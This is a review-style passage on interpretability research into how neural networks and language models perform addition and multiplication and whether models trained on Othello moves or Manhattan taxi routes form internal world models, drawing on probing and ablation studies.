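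*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that if a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 13. Each remainder alone allows several numbers, but only 13 fits both. Similarly, frequency 14 in Nanda's network favours 13, 21, 29 and other numbers about eight apart. The other frequencies favour numbers with other spacings, and only 13 fits them all.

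So the two networks use the same algorithm if we describe it as combining clues from several frequencies, but perhaps different algorithms if we also describe how they calculate each clue. Marr's algorithmic level allows both descriptions, one coarser and one finer. This is awkward for anyone who ties competence to a particular method, because whether the networks share a method depends on how detailed the description is, while their success at modular addition does not.

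### Rotation in a language model

Networks that only do modular addition are artificial, but Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, also found rotation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small 2024 model whose addition Lindsey and colleagues traced. Much of the text that language models learn from, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, the model has to know whether the next word will fit. A person can see how much room is left, but the model receives only a list of tokens.

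In one example, each line has room for 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 50, also called", has 42. The next word, "tin", fits, and the model writes it. When the atomic number is 13, the next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, and the model starts a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation in three stages:

1. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents the total as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. A similar curve represents the width of earlier lines.
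2. Other attention heads rotate one curve against the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A head of this kind responds strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of how many characters remain.
3. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the likely next word in directions almost at right angles to each other. A single flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't.

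Representing counts on a curve lets the model compare them with the line width. If the model represented each count as a distance along a straight line, its attention could only multiply the count by the width, and that product has no natural threshold where the line of text is full. The model would also need some very large values to keep 150 counts apart.

To check that the model uses the first curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced its position on that curve with the average position for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

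The method is general enough for the task. The model adapted to every width Gurnee and colleagues tried, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, and usually placed the breaks correctly by the third line. The same heads can also work with separators other than line breaks. But the method is less exact than modular addition. A probe trained to read the character count from the model's early layers was typically off by about five characters. Certain character sequences also disrupt the count, an effect Gurnee and colleagues compare to visual illusions.

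Unlike the addition network, this mechanism somewhat resembles biology. Each of the ten features that track the count responds to a particular range, much as place cells in a mouse's brain respond to particular places. The ranges also get wider as the count rises, as is common in animals' perception of number. The tests at different widths are better evidence of the model's competence than this resemblance, and they would be just as strong without it.

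### New combinations and new numbers

Two papers from 2026 examine how far circuits for modular addition generalize to inputs left out of training. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems with a modulus of 59 in which letters could stand for numbers. In a typical problem, *b* is set to 17 and the network has to compute *b* + 19. They left about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, so if they held out 1 + 3, they also held out *c* + 3 with *c* set to 1. They also kept some letters out of certain positions during training, so that *b*, for example, never came first in a sum.

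The finished network correctly answered 99.4% of problems with the missing number pairs and 99.6% of those with letters in new positions. Exoo and colleagues found that one part of the network looks up the value of each letter and passes it to the same addition circuit that handles plain numbers. When they ran that circuit alone on every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. Because the circuit receives two values, it works however the problem supplies them, whereas a memorised answer to "17 + 19" would be useless for a problem written as *b* + 19. They analysed only one training run in detail, and found that the network needed to see at least a quarter of the pairs to generalise.

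Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, tested diffusion models, a different kind of network that produces pictures by gradually removing noise. The models received pictures of two letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, and had to draw the letter for their sum. The researchers trained them on 90% of the pairs, and whenever they held out a pair, they also held out the same pair in reverse order. In the simplest version, with one picture for each letter, the model first memorised the training pairs and much later became almost perfect on the others. Kim and colleagues found the same formulas for adding angles inside this model. They leave open whether diffusion models learn comparable mechanisms for other tasks.

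Both experiments test new combinations of familiar numbers, not new numbers. Exoo's network could not be tested on a new number, because it has a token for each number from 0 to 58 and no way to receive 59. Someone who knows column addition can add longer numbers with the same rules. The rotation formula also works with any modulus, but a network trained on one modulus would have to learn new positions on new circles before it could use another, so its method is general only within a fixed and rather small range.

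The small range also makes the evidence stronger, because Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 pairs and didn't have to infer from its mechanism that it would succeed on untested ones. Exhaustive checking also helped with the Pizza, where part of the mechanism was unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by running the MLP layer on every possible input, without showing how its weights do the doubling. Researchers can test only a sample of inputs for Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks, because there is no complete list of the texts it might have to continue, and for sums of twenty-digit numbers, because there are too many. Their confidence about the remaining inputs depends on how well they understand the mechanism and on whether it is the one that produces the answer.

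## Whether language models add with one algorithm or many shortcuts

Language models learn ordinary addition from general text, and two research groups have studied how the models add. Both groups examined GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and Pythia-6.9B, from 2023. Each also examined one of two closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama models that Meta released in 2024.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a loose collection of rules. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concluded that they use the Clock, an algorithm that adds numbers by adding angles. The difference matters if competence requires a general method, because the Clock is a general method and a bag of heuristics may not be.

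### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues gave the models short prompts such as "226−68=", covering all four arithmetic operations. They concentrated on Llama 3 8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so has to produce the answer, 158, in one step. For each operation, they used 100 problems to find the circuit and another 100 to check it, all of which the model got right.

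They looked for the circuit by activation patching. While the model processed "226−68=", they replaced the output of one MLP layer or attention head with its output on another prompt, such as "21+17=". If the correct answer, 158, became less likely, or the other prompt's answer, 38, became more likely, the component mattered. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied information about one of the numbers or the operation to the position of the equals sign. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer at that position.

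To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside it with an average over many arithmetic prompts. They then measured *N*, the right answer's score divided by the highest score that any token received, and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

(*N*<sub>circuit</sub> − *N*<sub>none</sub>) / (*N*<sub>whole model</sub> − *N*<sub>none</sub>)

Here *N*<sub>none</sub> is the value when averages replace every component. Faithfulness averaged 0.96, so the circuit recovered nearly all of the right answer's relative score. This doesn't mean it got 96% of problems right, because an answer that narrowly loses to another still has a high *N*.

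About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the circuit's later MLP layers were enough for each operation. Many of them respond to simple patterns. One activates in subtraction when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, or to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Several of these rules together can give the answer, though no single one does. If one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours those ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 remain, and a third rule that favours 130 to 160 leaves only 158.

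The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation were heuristics. They then ran two ablation experiments:

- They switched off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%, and fell less on other problems.
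- They picked out the rules that apply to a particular problem and switched off their neurons. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons that belonged to other rules.

The second result is stronger because it shows that the rules predict which neurons a given problem needs. The modest effect in the first result also makes sense if several rules support each answer.

The method fails on some problems even when the numbers are small enough to be single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. Slightly more neurons had rules that applied to the problems the model got wrong, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's score was a little lower on those problems, so the rules that applied didn't raise that score enough.

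In Pythia, the rules developed gradually over training. At every stage the researchers examined, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. They concluded that the models neither memorise sums nor use a robust algorithm. They acknowledged that people had chosen the categories of rule, and that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

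### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the models represent numbers. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and found patterns in its residual stream that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, they also found a component that grows roughly in a straight line. They added a period of 100, partly because it was prominent and partly because people write numbers in base ten. On their account, the model represents a number *a* by nine quantities:

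*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call this a generalised helix.

The researchers tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced its activity for the first number in a sum, *a*, with its activity for a different number. If the model is working on 12 + 59, for example, inserting its activity for 36 should raise the score it gives the answer 95. They then repeated the test with simplified versions of the inserted activity. One was the fitted helix, another kept only the directions in which the activity varies most, and a third used powers of *a* instead of waves.

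These are the largest increases in the right answer's score on addition and five other tasks:

| Task | Real activity | Helix | Main directions | Powers of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
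| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activity, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix had only 66% of the effect. The main directions did better than the helix on that task, on division and on the equation, so the model probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

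Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18, helped by a few attention heads, turn them into the helix for *a* + *b*.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few more attention heads convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

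On the circle with period 10, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5, the last digit of the sum, 95.

The evidence is weakest for the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that a helix for *a* + *b* appears and affects the answer, but they couldn't isolate the calculation that produces it. A model that represents every number as a helix would represent 95 that way whatever method it used to reach it. The answer's helix also has less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. They accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together.

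### Estimating the total and fixing the last digit

Lindsey and colleagues found a third description when they traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two paths run side by side through the network:

| Path | Inputs | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | About 36, about 60 | "Near 36 plus near 60" | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Ends in 5 |

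Each feature in the third column works like an entry in a lookup table, linking a combination of inputs to a stored result. Many people memorise the table for last digits as children. The estimate of 92 is wrong, but 95 is the closest number to it that ends in 5. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer.

A rough estimate and an exact last digit give an exact total whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. That accuracy is easy to reach with two-digit numbers, but with ten-digit numbers the estimate would have to be within 5 of a total in the billions. The method works for any numbers in principle, but a model with limited precision can't extend it to much longer numbers without changing it.

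The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period begins at minute 6, and the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model predicts that the period will end at minute 45. It is also active in a table where costs rise by the same amount each month.

The best example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. The text contains neither the number 1959 nor a plus sign, but the same feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 contributes to the prediction of 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

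The model can also use a sum in a later calculation without writing it out. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also feed a later calculation that gives 27. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not help with any of these cases. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition remains unknown.

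### One addition module for sums and months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier researchers had found that the model represents months on a circle, which suggested that it might instead move six steps round that circle.

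They showed this by moving activity between the two kinds of problem. When they inserted activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as often as it answers such questions correctly on its own. When they inserted activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of transfers from months to sums gave the predicted number, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and none gave a month.

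The transfers also show where some wrong answers come from. In 63% of the tests where the model gave the wrong month, it had still computed the correct sum. For "twenty months after October", for example, it computed 30 but failed to convert it to June. These mistakes happened after the addition, so a wrong month alone doesn't show that the model can't add.

In Llama, most of the calculation takes place in 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. When Merullo and colleagues damaged OLMo-2's arithmetic by deleting narrowly used weights, they couldn't tell whether those weights held memorised sums or did the calculating. Although Llama is a different model, its 28 neurons show that a small, specialised part can calculate.

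The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that each group solves a smaller problem. To add 6 and 8, the group with period 5 adds their remainders after division by 5, which are 1 and 3, to get 4. The group with period 10 adds 6 and 8 and keeps only the last digit, which is also 4. The groups with longer periods distinguish 14 from 4, 24 and other numbers that end in 4.

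Llama's way of storing numbers resembles what engineers call a residue number system. Engineers normally choose periods with no common factor, so that each remainder adds new information. In Llama, the last digit already fixes the remainders for 2 and 5, so the short periods would be redundant if the calculation were exact. Goodfire suggests that the short periods compensate for imprecision on the circles with long periods. On the circle with period 100, 17 lies only 3.6° from 16 and 18, but on the circle with period 2 it lies opposite both. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

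The account has gaps. To steer the model towards a chosen sum, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circular patterns about ten times stronger than they naturally are, so other parts of the network probably also contribute. When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the extra errors came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the researchers missed some neurons with long periods. They also didn't study how the model converts 14 to February.

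### Whether many rules can be one algorithm

Much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from describing similar neurons in different terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J have responses that rise and fall in waves as the numbers change, with the same periods as the helix. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance. A neuron that responds to every even total follows a wave with period 2, but Nikankin and colleagues would say it follows a remainder rule.

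A range rule can also be part of a wave. A cosine with period 100 stays above half its maximum for a third of each cycle, or about 33 numbers, which is close to the width of the rule for results from 150 to 180. Unlike a range rule, though, a pure wave would peak again between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. Some neurons may therefore fit both descriptions and others only one.

Calling the rules shortcuts is also misleading. A shortcut depends on a coincidence in the data, but a number ending in 6 minus a smaller number ending in 8 always gives a number ending in 8. This rule gives only part of the answer, but column addition also contains partial rules, such as the one that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The rules don't have to run in a fixed order to form an algorithm either, since a residue number system computes all its remainders at the same time.

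Many rules can make up one algorithm if they cover every case and combine to give the right answer. Remainders together with a sufficiently accurate estimate of size do this. Feucht and colleagues' groups of neurons provide part of such a method, including some of the middle step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. So "many rules" and "one algorithm" can both accurately describe addition in Llama 3.1 8B, just as the Clock and the Pizza may be one algorithm at a coarse level and two at a finer one.

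Nikankin and colleagues are still right that nothing guarantees the rules cover every case. Even the best of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models got 200 of the 10,000 sums wrong, and GPT-J got 1,950 wrong. These errors could come from noise in a general method or from gaps in a collection of rules, and we can't tell which from the totals alone. The two accounts are also harder to reconcile for multiplication and division, where the helix explains less and no one has shown how the rules would fit together.

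Three kinds of test could help distinguish a general method of addition from a collection of shortcuts. A general method should work on longer numbers, or fail on them for a reason the method explains. It should also work when the same problem appears in a new format. Finally, researchers should be able to predict the pattern of its errors from the mechanism.

### Longer numbers and predictable carries

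In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it must determine what to carry into each column before it has written the digits to the right. People adding on paper avoid this problem by starting from the right.

Wen and colleagues think that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. To calculate it for a given column, divide the total of the next column to the right by 10, the total of the one after that by 100, and so on, and add the results. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136:

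(2 + 9 + 3)/10 + (3 + 2 + 6)/100 = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the first digit of the answer is 6, and the total is 651.

On their theory, the model's estimate contains random noise, so it makes mistakes when the carry potential is close to a whole number. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At 1.51, the chance of rounding to the wrong carry is less than one in a million. At 1.98, which should round down to 1, it is about 42%. A wrong carry usually changes the digit by one, the most common error the researchers saw. Errors were also frequent near whole numbers and rare between them, as the theory predicts.

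When the model wrote a wrong digit, probes could often still read the correct one from its internal activity. Wen and colleagues used separate readings of the column total and the carry potential to detect and correct errors as the model wrote.

This method resembles the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since both combine an exact remainder with a rough estimate of size. But Qwen3-4B applies it to one column at a time, so it doesn't need an estimate of the whole total that is accurate to within 5. That makes the method much easier to extend to long numbers. It also has a weakness that column addition lacks:

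3,333,333,333 + 6,666,666,666 = 9,999,999,999

3,333,333,333 + 6,666,666,667 = 10,000,000,000

A single change in the last column alters every digit of the answer. Column addition handles both sums equally well, but just before the first digit, their carry potentials differ by only about one part in a billion, far too little for a noisy estimate to distinguish.

So the errors on long sums look more like the limited precision of a general method than gaps in a collection of unrelated rules. The result doesn't transfer directly to the Llama models, which read up to three digits as one token. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that this difference in tokenization might matter.

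### The same problem in symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons when a problem is written in symbols, in words or in Python code. The format affects performance. On the same 2,520 multiplications, Llama 3 8B got 75.4% right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words.

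Researchers identified the most important neurons for each of three formats separately and kept those that appeared in all three lists. The overlap was greatest when each list contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Switching off the shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to recover nearly all of the right answer's relative score, as long as attention and the earlier layers stayed intact.

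Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit, not from different circuits.

The repairs are weaker evidence for this than the percentages make them seem. The answer had already been computed in the successful run, and many of the copied neurons raise the scores of particular answers, so copying them may just have supplied the answer. The repairs do show that later parts of the network can use these neurons' activity in each format.

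A more direct test is whether each neuron follows the same rules in all three formats. Naganna and colleagues sorted the rules into families, such as ranges and remainders, and a neuron could belong to several. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same families in every format, but the average across the four operations was 30.6%. A more lenient measure divides the number of families two formats share by the number that appear in either, and it averaged 0.75. So the models reuse neurons across formats, but the rules those neurons follow change somewhat.

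This is good evidence against separate collections of arithmetic shortcuts for each format. Lindsey and colleagues' examples with citations and Feucht and colleagues' examples with months support the same conclusion across more varied material. But formats can also share a collection of shortcuts, so these results are stronger evidence that models reuse mechanisms across formats than that those mechanisms form a complete method for addition.

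### Errors in multiplication

Multiplication tests whether a model's errors remain predictable when the task gets harder. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. They included every pair of numbers with up to two digits and took random samples of the larger problems. The models had to answer directly, without tools.

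Because long multiplication ends with an addition, Bolton and colleagues checked whether Wen and colleagues' theory also predicts errors there. For two-digit problems in Qwen3.5-2B, the errors didn't gather around whole-number carry potentials, and the theory fitted worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. One likely reason is that multiplication combines several intermediate products, which makes the carries larger. In a sum of three numbers, the carry potential stays below 3, while in 99 × 99 it reaches 17.

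They found another pattern in the tens column. When Qwen3.5-2B wrote the wrong digit there, that digit was odd or even in agreement with the correct one 92.7% of the time. A random wrong digit would agree only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits are odd or even in the same way as the right one. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the correct parity | Multiplications correct |
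|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also only 1.1% away from the right ones on average. This fits a method that preserves rough size and whether digits are odd or even, but loses more precise information. In the leftmost columns, which only the larger problems reach, most of the model's wrong digits were off by one, so carries may still cause errors there.

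However, Bolton and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal activity, and the parity effect is nearly absent from Llama and Gemma. The low accuracy of these two models may hide it. Still, Llama 3.1 8B has neurons for odd and even sums, so finding a parity feature doesn't let us predict errors in every task or related model. Qwen3.5-0.8B also has a weaker parity effect than its larger relative, even though it gets more answers right.

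The evidence that language models use a general method is much weaker for multiplication than for addition. Qwen3.5-2B correctly answered about two thirds of the multiplication problems with one- and two-digit numbers, but only 26.5% of those with two three-digit numbers. Accuracy could fall this way because noise accumulates in a general procedure, but nobody has yet identified such a procedure in these models.

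### Written working and calculators

A current model can work out a long answer in steps. If it adds 123 + 392 + 136 from the right, it can begin with 3 + 2 + 6 = 11, write down 1 and record the carry of 1. The carry is then an exact number in the text, so the model doesn't have to estimate it from columns it hasn't added yet. However long the three numbers are, no column can total more than 29, because three nines make 27 and the carry is at most 2.

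Written working can therefore turn a mechanism that is reliable only for small sums into a general method. It doesn't matter much whether the model finds 3 + 2 + 6 by rotation, by many rules or from memory, as long as it gets every step right. But even if errors are rare, the chance of making at least one grows with the number of steps. A model that gets 98% of its steps right has only an 82% chance of completing ten independent steps without a mistake, while one that gets 99.9% right has a 99% chance. This is why the models in Zhang's tests could get nearly every step of a ten-digit multiplication right and still get the wrong answer.

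Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations. A model with a calculator still has to recognise that a problem calls for addition, copy the numbers correctly and use the result.

It is fair to let a person use paper for long multiplication, and it seems just as fair to let a model write out its steps. If the person needs a calculator, we would credit her with knowing when to multiply, but not with being able to do it herself.

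## Whether models of board games, taxi routes and orbits track the world behind their data

A written sum contains everything a model needs to work out the answer, but other tasks depend on something the text doesn't state, such as the position on a board after thirty moves or the street corner a taxi has reached after twelve turns. Researchers call this hidden situation the state. A world model is an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever generates the data.

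A network might also perform well without a world model if it learned enough local rules, such as which way taxis usually turn after a certain pair of streets. As with the rules that language models use for addition, it matters whether these local rules cover every case. If a network passes the usual tests using only local rules, does it still lack something that a world model would supply? Researchers have mostly studied this in small networks trained on one kind of data, because they know the true state and rules behind that data.

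### A board the model never sees

Othello is a two-player game played on an 8 × 8 board. Players take turns placing a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of their own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip many times, so working out which moves are legal from a list of earlier moves requires tracking which discs have flipped.

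In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and received no information about the board's shape, the colours or the rules. They trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

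The version that learned from random games picked an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. When Li and colleagues retrained it without any game that began at C5, one of the four possible openings, it still picked an illegal move just 0.02% of the time, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted values, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks themselves, got as few as 1.7% wrong. A powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, but non-linear probes got over 25% wrong on an untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to recover.

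Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by adjusting its activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

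The strongest evidence came from positions that no legal game can reach. The network made 0.06 mistakes per position on these, compared with 2.59 without the adjustment. It couldn't have learned responses to these positions from its training games, so it must have worked out legal moves from its representation of the board.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. The failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Linear probes trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with only about 75% for probes trained on "black", "white" and "empty".

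A little algebra explains the difference. Let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then

*m* = *c* × *t*

is 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. If the network stores *m*, a probe that looks for colour has to calculate *m* × *t*, and a linear probe can't multiply two values. It can still recognise empty squares, but it has to guess the colour of the others. Since roughly half the squares are empty over an average game, this would give an accuracy of about 75%.

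The network's description of the board also suits its task better, because a rule for legal moves based on "my" discs and "yours" is the same for both players, whereas a rule about black and white needs two versions. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this description by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to its activity. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 mistakes per position, and erasing one left 0.02.

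Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have wrongly concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board, because the network's representation differed from the researcher's. They also imagine a model of gravity in which a neuron stores the square of the distance between two objects. Squared distance may be the more natural quantity for the model because Newton's law uses it, even though it looks like an awkward way to represent distance.

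The result extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the board layout, and report that the models' board features were very similar.

### A board assembled from local rules

A person following an Othello game updates the board after each move. Each update depends on the one before, and Nanda and colleagues note that a network working this way would need as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves, so it must compute the board in some other way.

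Researchers who examined the network's neurons in 2024 found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 already hold discs. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is sometimes wrong, because a disc on B4 or C4 may belong to the current player, but later layers usually correct the mistake. The rule doesn't apply to similar positions elsewhere on the board. Other neurons respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

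A person needs one rule for trapping discs, which applies to any line on the board. The network seems to use many local rules instead, although the researchers couldn't rule out that it also has a more compact method. This finding about how the network computes the state of the game is compatible with the earlier probes and interventions, which show that it represents that state, because many local rules can together produce an accurate board.

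The network's internal board also becomes less important late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the network had every square right with the first layer where it had every legal move right. From about move 30, it often got the moves right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. This may be because nearly every empty square becomes a legal move towards the end, so a simpler rule is enough. The probes also became less accurate, perhaps because the network no longer needed the whole board. But the network still used the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues altered it, the predictions changed to match, with an average of only 0.112 mistakes per position.

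### Testing for equal and different states

Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model in some games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

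Their better tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a world, two sequences that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. If they lead to different states, there is some continuation that one allows and the other doesn't, though it may be long. A result called the Myhill–Nerode theorem makes this precise, and Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from it:

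- **Compression** asks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. In Othello, these might be two openings that produce the same board.
- **Distinction** asks whether the model recognises the continuations that separate two different states. Its recall is the share of these continuations that the model gets right.

A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold, normally 1%. Both tests use only the model's predictions, so they don't require any particular mechanism or internal code. A patchwork of rules can pass if the rules always respond to the state and not to how the model reached it.

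The Othello-GPT trained on random games passed, scoring 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, where a perfect world model would score 1 on both. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. Part of this difference may come from what each version learned to predict. Experts avoid bad moves, so a model trained on their games may assign a legal but bad move a probability below 1% even if it represents the board perfectly.

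Another experiment avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues had each version play out whole games, and both completed every game without an illegal move. When each move had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, the version that learned from random games still completed 97% of its games, but the championship version completed only 5%. The championship version therefore can't reliably follow the board outside the kind of game that experts play.

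### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took start and end points from real taxi rides and represented the streets as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 links. They generated the routes themselves. Some were shortest paths, some were shortest paths after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and some were random walks. The training data included each route's start, destination and list of compass directions, but no map.

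All three models appeared to have learned the city's street map. Nearly 100% of their turns followed a real street, and linear probes could identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time between starts and destinations that had never been paired in training.

The new tests gave a different picture. For detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the model's turns with random valid ones, always leaving a possible way to the destination:

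| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with imitation traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

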